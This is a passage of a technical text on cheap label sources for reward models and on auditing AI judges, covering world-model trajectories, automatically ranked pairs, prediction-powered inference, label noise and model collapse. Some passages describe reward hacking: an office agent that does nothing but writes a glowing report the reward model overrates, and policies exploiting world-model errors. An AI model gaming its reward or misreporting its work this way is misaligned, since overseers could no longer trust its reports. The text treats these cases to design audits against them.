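Building informative trajectories by optimisation is slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip in Car Racing. Their own method, DROPJ, has a person create the trajectories by playing the game inside the world model:

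1. A world model trains on 600 recorded episodes of real play, most of them careful and some deliberately unsafe.
2. A person plays ten episodes inside the world model with the arrow keys, about half a minute each, and drives onto the grass on purpose in some of them.
3. The program cuts these episodes into 20-step clips and pairs them at random. For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better.
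4. A reward model trains on the answers, and the car drives in the real game by model predictive control.

The safety answers act as reasons for a preference and change the label's value. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, it is 0.75. If both are unsafe or equally good, it is 0.5. The label is 0 if only the second clip is safe, and 0.25 if both are safe and the person prefers the second. Under the usual preference loss, a label of 0.75 gives the lowest loss when the first clip's total reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, above the second's. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips.

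Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritise safety, but its proof shows something weaker: when the model rates two clips equally, a safety label adjusts it twice as strongly as an ordinary preference does (0.5 versus 0.25). This makes safer driving more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The scheme also treats all unsafe clips as equal, so an office agent that emailed one wrong person would rank no higher than one that emailed everybody.

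Most experiments of this kind use a scripted teacher, but Kazantzidis and colleagues couldn't, so they used people. The game computes its score from the car's position on the track, and a clip from the world model is only a series of predicted images, with no car position to score. Reddy and colleagues had avoided this problem by training a model on real driving to simulate the user.

Only one person supplied the feedback for the main results, and a second labelled everything again for DROPJ. The comparison also included ReQueST and three simpler variants of DROPJ: DROS, which keeps the human play but uses ReQueST's step-by-step marks; DROP, which uses plain preferences; and DROPe, which also allows ties.

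| Method | Who creates the clips | Answers for the best model | Time answering | Time creating clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimisation | 3,675 marks | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of waiting |
| DROS | A person playing | 2,205 marks | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
| DROP | A person playing | 500 preferences | 59 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
| DROPe | A person playing | 500 preferences | 62 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
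| DROPJ | A person playing | 500 preferences with reasons | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of play |

These times leave out the 600 recordings. At half a minute each, playing them would take about five hours, more than four times as long as answering the questions. The recordings also contain unsafe driving, so DROPJ's claim of completely safe training needs care, although the method itself never drives a real car onto the grass.

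Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each method's best model on ten drives. Human play gave higher returns than optimisation, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), and the two didn't differ in how much time the car spent on the grass. Preferences with reasons clearly beat step-by-step marks on both measures. With reasons added to the preferences, the car slowed down for bends and spent less time on the grass, but its return was lower than that of DROPe, whose car took more risks.

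With the second person's labels, DROPJ averaged a return of 2,086 and spent no time on the grass. A standard algorithm trained in the real game with the game's own score reached about 2,800, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ reached about three-quarters of that return without its agent practising in the real game. But ten drives with one trained model show how results vary between tracks, not between labellers or training runs. Picking the best model for each method before the comparison also makes the differences look more certain than they are.

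The second set of labels shows how much answers can vary. Both people skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the world model had produced impossible images. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs with two safe clips. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, DROPJ's return fell only a little, while DROP and DROPe got much worse. Errors about safety harmed DROPJ far more. It kept the car mostly off the grass with up to 10% of those answers wrong, but its performance collapsed above 15%.

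A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious fault in each pair. Each fault had its own weight, so the developers could choose which one the car should avoid most. When the game had potholes but no other cars, a weight of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the two weights had the opposite effect. The weights are harder to set when one fault can cause another. Lowering the weight for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one. The harder version also needed more human work, with 60 played episodes and up to 1,500 preferences, and the labeller had to skip more pairs because of the world model's errors.

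DROPJ worked with a surprisingly poor world model. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the model could barely generate a bend, but the car still drove well. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive at all. This tolerance probably depends on the task, since staying on a grey road between green verges requires only a simple rule. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colours of both the road and the grass, performance dropped sharply.

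### Asking which clip is realistic

DROPJ's labellers skipped clips in which the world model had made an obvious mistake. Such mistakes are useful, because a policy that plans in the world model will exploit them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze. In one generated run the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in seven steps, and in another it passes through the wall and arrives in three. A person asked which run does the task better may well choose the second, and the reward model then learns to reward walking through walls. The same person will choose the first run if asked which is more realistic, and that answer can be used to correct the world model.

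The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one substitution. In place of the total reward, it uses the log probability that the world model gives to each clip:

P(A judged more realistic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log p(A) − log p(B))))

Suppose the company's world model predicts what follows when the agent sends an invitation to a misspelled address, and it gives "delivered" a probability of 0.8 and "returned with an error" a probability of 0.2. The formula then predicts that a person will judge delivery more realistic with a probability of 0.8. If the person picks the error message, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and training makes the error message more probable without involving the reward model.

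A single preference label gives very little information about how an environment works. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models for small puzzles from preferences alone, they needed around a million labels to match what they got from 1,000 ordinary recorded steps. At the three to five seconds per label that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person would need 830 to 1,390 hours to provide a million. Where a developer can record more real steps, doing so takes far less work.

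Repairing an existing world model takes fewer labels. RENEW trains three versions of the model and asks most of its questions about the situations where their predictions differ most. It measures these differences again after each round of labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models on 500 recorded steps from mazes of different sizes, then added 1,600 preferences. The table shows the share of steps that each model predicted correctly.

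| Maze | Before | 1,600 preferences, situations chosen at random | 1,600 preferences, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The remaining errors still add up over a long run. If errors are independent, a model that is right on 97.2% of steps gets every step of a 20-step run right 57% of the time. At the pre-repair accuracy of 87.6% per step, it would do so 7% of the time.

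Random questions can make a world model worse. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 preferences about randomly chosen situations raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. This is probably because the world model generates both options in a question, and both can be wrong. Training then strengthens the less wrong option, which can overwrite correct predictions in situations the model already handled well. Choosing questions by disagreement isn't always better, though. On two classic control tasks with continuous movement, random questions gave lower errors when each question offered two options, perhaps because disagreement predicts error less well there.

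A program, not a person, answered these questions by comparing each option with the true next state and picking the closer one, far more exactly than a person could. Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't test the claim that people will reject the run through the wall, but it is plausible, and they cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably spotted physical errors in generated video. They also measured only the world model's accuracy and uncertainty, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model still exploited it.

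Unrealistic clips are harder to spot in office software than in a maze, because everyone knows that walls are solid but few employees know whether deleting a calendar entry also releases the meeting room. The company would do better to answer questions like that by trying the action in a test account. People could still catch obvious errors, such as a guest who vanishes from the list between two screens. The labelling tool could ask about realism first, and about quality only when both clips are believable. Pairs like those DROPJ's labellers skipped would then help to repair the world model.

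### Ranking trajectories by how much noise they contain

Sometimes a developer can produce trajectories whose ranking is known in advance. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), by Brown and colleagues, does this with a method called D-REX. D-REX trains a policy to imitate demonstrations, which may be far from perfect, then runs the policy with increasing amounts of noise, for instance by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, trains a reward model on the ranking, and trains a new policy on that reward. An earlier method, T-REX, needed people to rank the demonstrations.

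Five noise levels with 20 runs each yield 4,000 pairs of runs from different levels, all ranked without human labels. The new policy can also do better than the demonstrator. If noise makes the office agent wander between windows, the reward model learns to score wandering lower, and the new policy may wander less than the demonstrator did.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise always makes the result worse. The second assumption can fail in office work. Suppose a run takes 40 steps and a single random click spoils it. With 1% noise, 67% of runs contain no random click, compared with 13% at 5% noise and about one run in 7,500 at 20% noise. Runs with 20% and 40% noise therefore almost all fail, and ranking one above the other teaches the reward model only that fewer stray clicks are better. Noise can also help. If the imitating policy gets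 stuck clicking a greyed-out button, a random click may free it, so a noisy run can succeed where the clean one failed, but D-REX would still rank the clean run higher.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that the noise assumption may not hold in more complex domains. It also points out that D-REX trains its policy on a fixed reward model, which becomes unreliable when the policy reaches situations absent from the demonstrations. The newer method does not add noise, but estimates from the data how skilled the different demonstrators were. This suits recordings from several sources, such as logs from successive versions of an office agent, whereas D-REX assumes demonstrators of similar skill.

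### Pairing the best and the worst of many attempts

*West-of-N* (Pace et al., 2024) introduced a simpler way to get ranked pairs for language models. A reward model first trains on human preferences. The policy then writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair. The reward model trains again with these pairs added. This is a form of pseudo-labelling that creates pairs the reward model can label confidently, rather than selecting them from existing data. Because the responses come from the current policy, they cover the behaviour that the reward model will have to score.

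West-of-N assumes that the reward model correctly ranks the best responses above the worst, even if it often misjudges two similar ones. This holds when its errors are random. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and both are normally distributed, it ranks two random responses correctly 67% of the time, but the ones it scores highest and lowest out of 16 about 92% of the time.

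The assumption fails when some attempts exploit the reward model. Suppose the office agent does nothing in 5% of its attempts but writes a glowing report, and the reward model scores such reports above everything else. The more attempts the developer samples, the more likely the highest-scoring one is to be one of these.

| Attempts sampled | Pair ranked correctly, if errors are random | Top attempt is a false report, if 5% of attempts are |
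|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 8 | 86% | 34% |
| 16 | 92% | 56% |

Sampling more attempts therefore makes the labels more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other, and the reward model's scores don't show which case applies. When the labels become less accurate, retraining strengthens the error, as it did with the preference for long reports. People can quickly tell which case they have by checking some of the winners, much as they review the highest-reward trajectories in ReQueST. With 16 attempts per task, about 11 of every 20 winners would be false reports, and an annotator who spent 7.5 minutes on each winner could check 20 in two and a half hours.

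## Checking the quality of labels and trajectories

An annotator who checks 20 winners will notice if half of them are false reports. Most faults in cheap labels are rarer or harder to see, so the company needs a planned audit. The audit compares an AI judge's labels with human labels held out of training, and the same steps work for a reward model.

### Setting labels aside

Before any training, the company picks 200 of its 10,000 runs at random and has people label them as an audit set. At 7.5 minutes each, this takes 25 hours and leaves 300 of its 500 labels for training. The choice has to be random because labels from active selection would need inverse-probability weighting to give a correct average. If the agent made several attempts at a task in the audit set, the other attempts should stay out of the training data too. Otherwise a reward model may do well in the audit just by recognising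 the task.

Nobody should use the audit labels to choose between models or set a threshold. If 20 reward models are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 85% on 200 labels by luck. Some of the other 300 labels can be used for those choices.

### Agreement between people

A second annotator labels 50 of the 200 runs without seeing the first annotator's answers. Chance alone would again produce 68% agreement if each person passes 80% of the runs. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the statistics that *Metric Match* lists for comparing judges with people, corrects for this:

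alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the annotators agree on 85% of runs, alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.32 = 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement between annotators also gives a rough error rate for single labels. If each annotator is independently wrong with probability e, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 85% then implies that e is about 8%, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator on only 92% of runs. That error rate is too high for auditing a judge that may be wrong only 10% of the time. The company should have a second person label the remaining 150 runs, which takes another 19 hours, and a third person settle the disagreements.

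It should also read the disputed runs to find out why people disagreed. If the annotators understood the task differently, clearer instructions help. If they overlooked something, more time with the calendar and sent mail helps. If they want different things, the share of people who approved the run is a more accurate label than a forced verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of annotator drift, in which labels change over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Putting ten already labelled runs back into the queue each month would be an easy way to notice drift.

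### The judge's agreement with people

The company now compares the AI judge's verdicts with the settled human labels, counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 16 of the 200 runs (8%) and wrongly fails 4 (2%). Its verdicts match the human labels on 90% of the runs, but the success rate they give is six percentage points too high.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with people often and still be biased. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of runs can overestimate or underestimate a policy's success rate by up to ten points, and this bias can differ between policies. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two policies is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points.

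A judge can even rank models that are better than itself in reverse order. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. If the judge uses its own answers as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the standard MMLU knowledge test, supplied the answer key, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably.

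The judge should also give consistent results when it grades the same item more than once. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when sampled with ordinary randomness. When the expert model that Ye and Benton used for stories graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging four independent gradings halves the standard deviation but leaves any bias unchanged.

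If the judge wrongly passes runs because the final report sounds confident, the company needs to give it the calendar and the sent mail as evidence, or instruct it to ignore the report. The company then needs fresh labels to test the revised judge, because it used the old ones to find the fault.

### Calibration

A calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. To check this, the company groups held-out comparisons by the reward model's confidence and counts the correct predictions in each group. If the model is 95% confident in each of 100 predictions but only 80 are correct, it is badly overconfident, and the gap is far too large to be chance.

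In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model made 433 errors on RewardBench. In those errors, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means 98% confidence in the wrong answer. A model that also learned how strongly people preferred each response made 282 errors, with an average difference of 0.5. The drop in errors is better evidence than the smaller score difference, because the two models' rewards are on different scales.

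A common remedy is to divide every difference in reward by a constant. Confidence of 95% corresponds to a difference of 2.94 and accuracy of 80% to one of 1.39, so the constant here is about 2.1. Dividing by it corrects the thresholds for accepting pseudo-labels or sending cases to people, but it can't correct a wrong ranking because it doesn't change which response the model prefers. For accepted labels to be at least 90% reliable, the original confidence would have to be at least 99%. One constant works only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree throughout, which can be checked using the other confidence groups.

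### Errors by subgroup

A judge can have an acceptable average error rate and still be unreliable on one group of runs. The company should therefore break down the 20 errors by task type, run length, language and length of the final report. If ten of the errors fall among 30 long runs and ten among the other 170, the error rates are 33% and 6%. With only 30 long runs, though, the true rate for long runs could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, and if the company checks 20 groups, one may well look bad by chance. It should then label more long runs, chosen at random.

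If the problem is real, people can take over judging the long runs, or the company can correct each group's average separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of true and false passes in the estimate and allows these rates to differ between groups.

Correcting a judge's apparent bias can make the judge less accurate if people share the preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a correction for length on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries in which people scored longer ones higher. The share of the best summaries that the judge identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers and also favoured detail, the share of best answers identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Before correcting for the length of the agent's reports, the company could show people the same run with a long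 and a short report. If the length changes the judge's verdicts but not theirs, the correction is justified.

### Errors on the newest policy's behaviour

All these results describe the policy that produced the 200 runs, and training changes that policy. Ye and Benton used advantage correlation to measure how well their proxy reward models agreed with the expert, and found that agreement fell as training continued. It fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise against. With the proxy that predicted only numerical scores, each update to the proxy raised agreement sharply, but agreement dropped again within a few hundred training steps.

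The company should therefore label a random sample of the newest policy's runs after each round of training. If wrong passes rose from 8% on the old runs to 24% on the new ones, while wrong fails stayed at 2%, the policy would probably have found something that the judge overrates. The company should then label more runs that show the new behaviour, retrain the reward model, and resume from the last policy whose human-judged results were still improving. Labels from the random sample can go into training only after the audit has used them, and the next round then needs a new sample.

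Even if people confirm that the new policy is better, the labels may not be the reason. A control run with constant rewards tests whether they are.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap scores with a few human labels to estimate an average. It measures the judge's bias on the runs that have both, then subtracts it from the judge's average over all runs:

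corrected rate = judge's average on all runs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the runs with both

Suppose the judge passes 66% of the 10,000 office runs. It wrongly passed 8% of the 200 audit runs and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected success rate is 66 − 8 + 2 = 60%.

The estimate has two sources of random error. The judge's labels have a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, spread over 10,000 runs. The difference between human and judge is −1 in 8% of cases, +1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, spread over 200 runs. Together:

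variance = 0.224/10,000 + 0.0964/200 = 0.000504

The square root gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 points. Reaching 2.2 points without the judge would take about 476 human labels, so the method saves 276 labels, or 34.5 hours. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 200 human labels, so even if the judge scored unlimited runs, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 498 human labels.

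The correction is needed because many biased scores give a precise but wrong answer. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals covered the true value as often as they should, whereas treating predictions as real labels gave invalid results.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. In the office example, the best weight is 0.80, which lowers the standard error to 2.1 points and makes the estimate as precise as one based on about 521 human labels.

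### When the correction gains nothing

The judge helps only if it can distinguish successes from failures among the runs being evaluated. Suppose the agent improves until 90% of its runs succeed, and most of the remaining failures are too subtle for the judge to catch. If the judge wrongly passes 8% of all runs and wrongly fails 2%, it still agrees with people on 90% of them. But the plain correction now has a standard error of 2.2 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 from the human labels alone. With the best weight, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 216 human labels, compared with the 200 actually collected.

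Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The method is therefore least useful for evaluating a new model that may be better than every available judge.

With very few labels, PPI++ can also do worse than ignoring the judge, because it has to estimate the weight from those labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed scores and n human labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. Using the same labels for both the weight and the estimate also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. In one test with 20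 labels and a correlation of 0.81, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Estimating the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, removes the bias. This split also raises the required correlation to 0.10 with 200 labels and 0.35 with 20. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, it increases the variance by 1% with 200 labels and 11% with 20. The company's judge has a correlation of about 0.79, well above both thresholds.

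The human labels must also come from the same policy as the runs being scored. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the newest policy's runs, and a correction based on an earlier policy's labels gives a success rate of 74%. If the judge wrongly passes 24% of all the newest policy's runs and wrongly fails 2%, the actual success rate is 58%, and the apparent improvement disappears.

Finally, the method corrects an average but not the individual labels, so a policy trained on the judge's 10,000 verdicts would still learn from every trajectory the judge wrongly passed.

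### Random and systematic errors in training labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* measured how random label errors affect a language-model reward model. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-based models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven levels of preference, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. Before training, it replaced some labels with random levels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, two of its parts, and a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

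| Labels replaced | RewardBench | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

A random label often still points in the right direction, so the model may be less tolerant of wrong labels than it seems. Because only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference, replacing half the labels with random ones reverses about 21% of all labels. Hard comparisons suffered more than ordinary ones, so an audit with mostly easy cases would underestimate the damage. Each row comes from one training run, so small differences are unreliable.

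The same experiment also tested noise described as "systematic", and accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when this noise affected every label. This is weak evidence about the effect of bias, because the noise moved each label one level up or down with equal probability, so it had no consistent direction and never reversed a preference.

*ABC-Align* (2026), which applies prediction-powered correction to preference training, includes a set-up in which the effect of systematic bias is easy to calculate. Each item has 20 random features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher uses the true weights plus an added bias. If the bias is as large as the true weights and at right angles to them, the teacher's weights point 45 degrees away from the true ones, and it prefers the wrong item in 45/180, or 25%, of pairs. A model trained on unlimited labels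 from this teacher will also be wrong on 25% of pairs. If the labels instead followed the true weights but 25% were reversed at random, the model would eventually learn the true weights.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people can be biased in this way too. Raters who work under the same conditions may shift their preferences together on certain prompts, and a reward model will learn the shift as if it were part of what people want. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that training a policy on such a reward model can enlarge the error.

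For random errors at a known rate, a correction to the loss can help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the version in Robust DPO. If a fraction ε of labels is reversed, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

In the first office example, the correction with ε = 0.1 changes the two losses from 0.31 and 1.31 to about 0.19 and 1.44. If a person truly prefers attempt A, nine labels in ten will favour it, and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as with perfect labels. The correction removes the bias, but the randomness remains. At ε = 0.5, the correction would divide by zero.

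Choosing ε is difficult. The guide gives a range of 5 to 20% for most real annotation, but *Optimal Transport* flags 39% of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF as noisy. Some of the flagged labels may reflect unusual tastes or close calls rather than mistakes. Errors are also rarely equally likely on every pair, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of reversal for each pair from its content. But if annotators consistently miss uninvited guests on long lists, it is safest to correct the instructions and relabel those runs.

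### Training repeatedly on generated data

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model trains on data generated by the previous one, the models lose rare content first. They called this decline model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it to a progressive loss of information about the real data. For example, if 1% of office runs cancel a meeting with an outside client, a sample of 100 generated runs has a 37% chance of containing no such cancellation. A model trained only on a sample without one can't learn the behaviour, so the behaviour will be missing from all later generations.

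*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. Estimating a simple average shows why. Let v be the variance of the error from one batch of data. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error, and after ten generations the variance is 10v. If the batches accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data, so its error counts a tenth as much and adds v/100 to the variance. The total after ten generations is

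v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) = 1.55v

and it never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow.

This protects against random error, but a consistent bias still builds up. If a world model makes every generated batch too optimistic by the same small amount, the average after ten generations is off by nine times that amount when each batch replaces the earlier data, and by 1.9 times when each batch is added to it. With accumulation the bias keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

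Fresh real data in every generation would limit both kinds of error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites theoretical work from 2025 on how to balance real and synthetic data. In the simple case of an average, with equal amounts of new real and newly generated data in each generation, the long-run variance depends on the weight w given to the real data:

long-run variance = v × [w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

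| Weight on real data | Long-run variance | Long-run bias, as a multiple of the bias in one generated batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3v | 9 |
| 30% | 1.1v | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.67v | 1 |
| 62% | 0.62v | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0v | 0 |

A weight of 62% gives the lowest variance. Generated data helps here because the previous model learned from earlier real data that the current batch doesn't contain. If the generator is biased, the best weight is higher. These figures help explain the mechanism, but they aren't meant as settings for training an agent. The company should at least keep its original 10,000 runs, mark generated runs as generated, and count rare tasks in each new batch.

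### Typical errors and the cheapest tests

| Data source | Typical error | Sign of it | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | Missed details or different standards | Annotators disagree more than expected | A second person labels 50 runs |
| Labels from active selection | Averages that don't match the pool | Their success rate differs from a random sample's | Compare them with the audit set |
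| AI judge | Too many passes for confident reports | Wrong passes far outnumber wrong fails | People check 50 runs that the judge passed |
| Pseudo-labels | Confident mistakes that retraining reinforces | Confidence is higher than accuracy | People check 50 of the accepted labels |
| Old labels | A different standard of success | Old and new labels differ mostly in one direction | Relabel 100 old runs |
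| Old recordings | Missing behaviour | The new policy takes actions that the recordings lack | Count how often each action appears |
| Simulated software | Wrong rules | Simulated screens differ from recorded ones | Replay recorded actions in the simulator |
| Simulated users | Too polite and too informative | The agent succeeds less often with people | People repeat a few easy and hard tasks |
| Scripted teacher | No human mistakes | The saving in labels shrinks when answers contain errors | Reverse 10% and 30% of the answers |
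| World model | Impossible events | Labellers skip clips or call them unrealistic | Ask people which of two clips is more realistic |
| Automatically ranked pairs | Winners that exploit the reward model | High scores for runs that did no work | People check 20 winners |
| Repeatedly generated data | Loss of rare behaviour | Rare tasks become less common in each generation | Count them in every batch |
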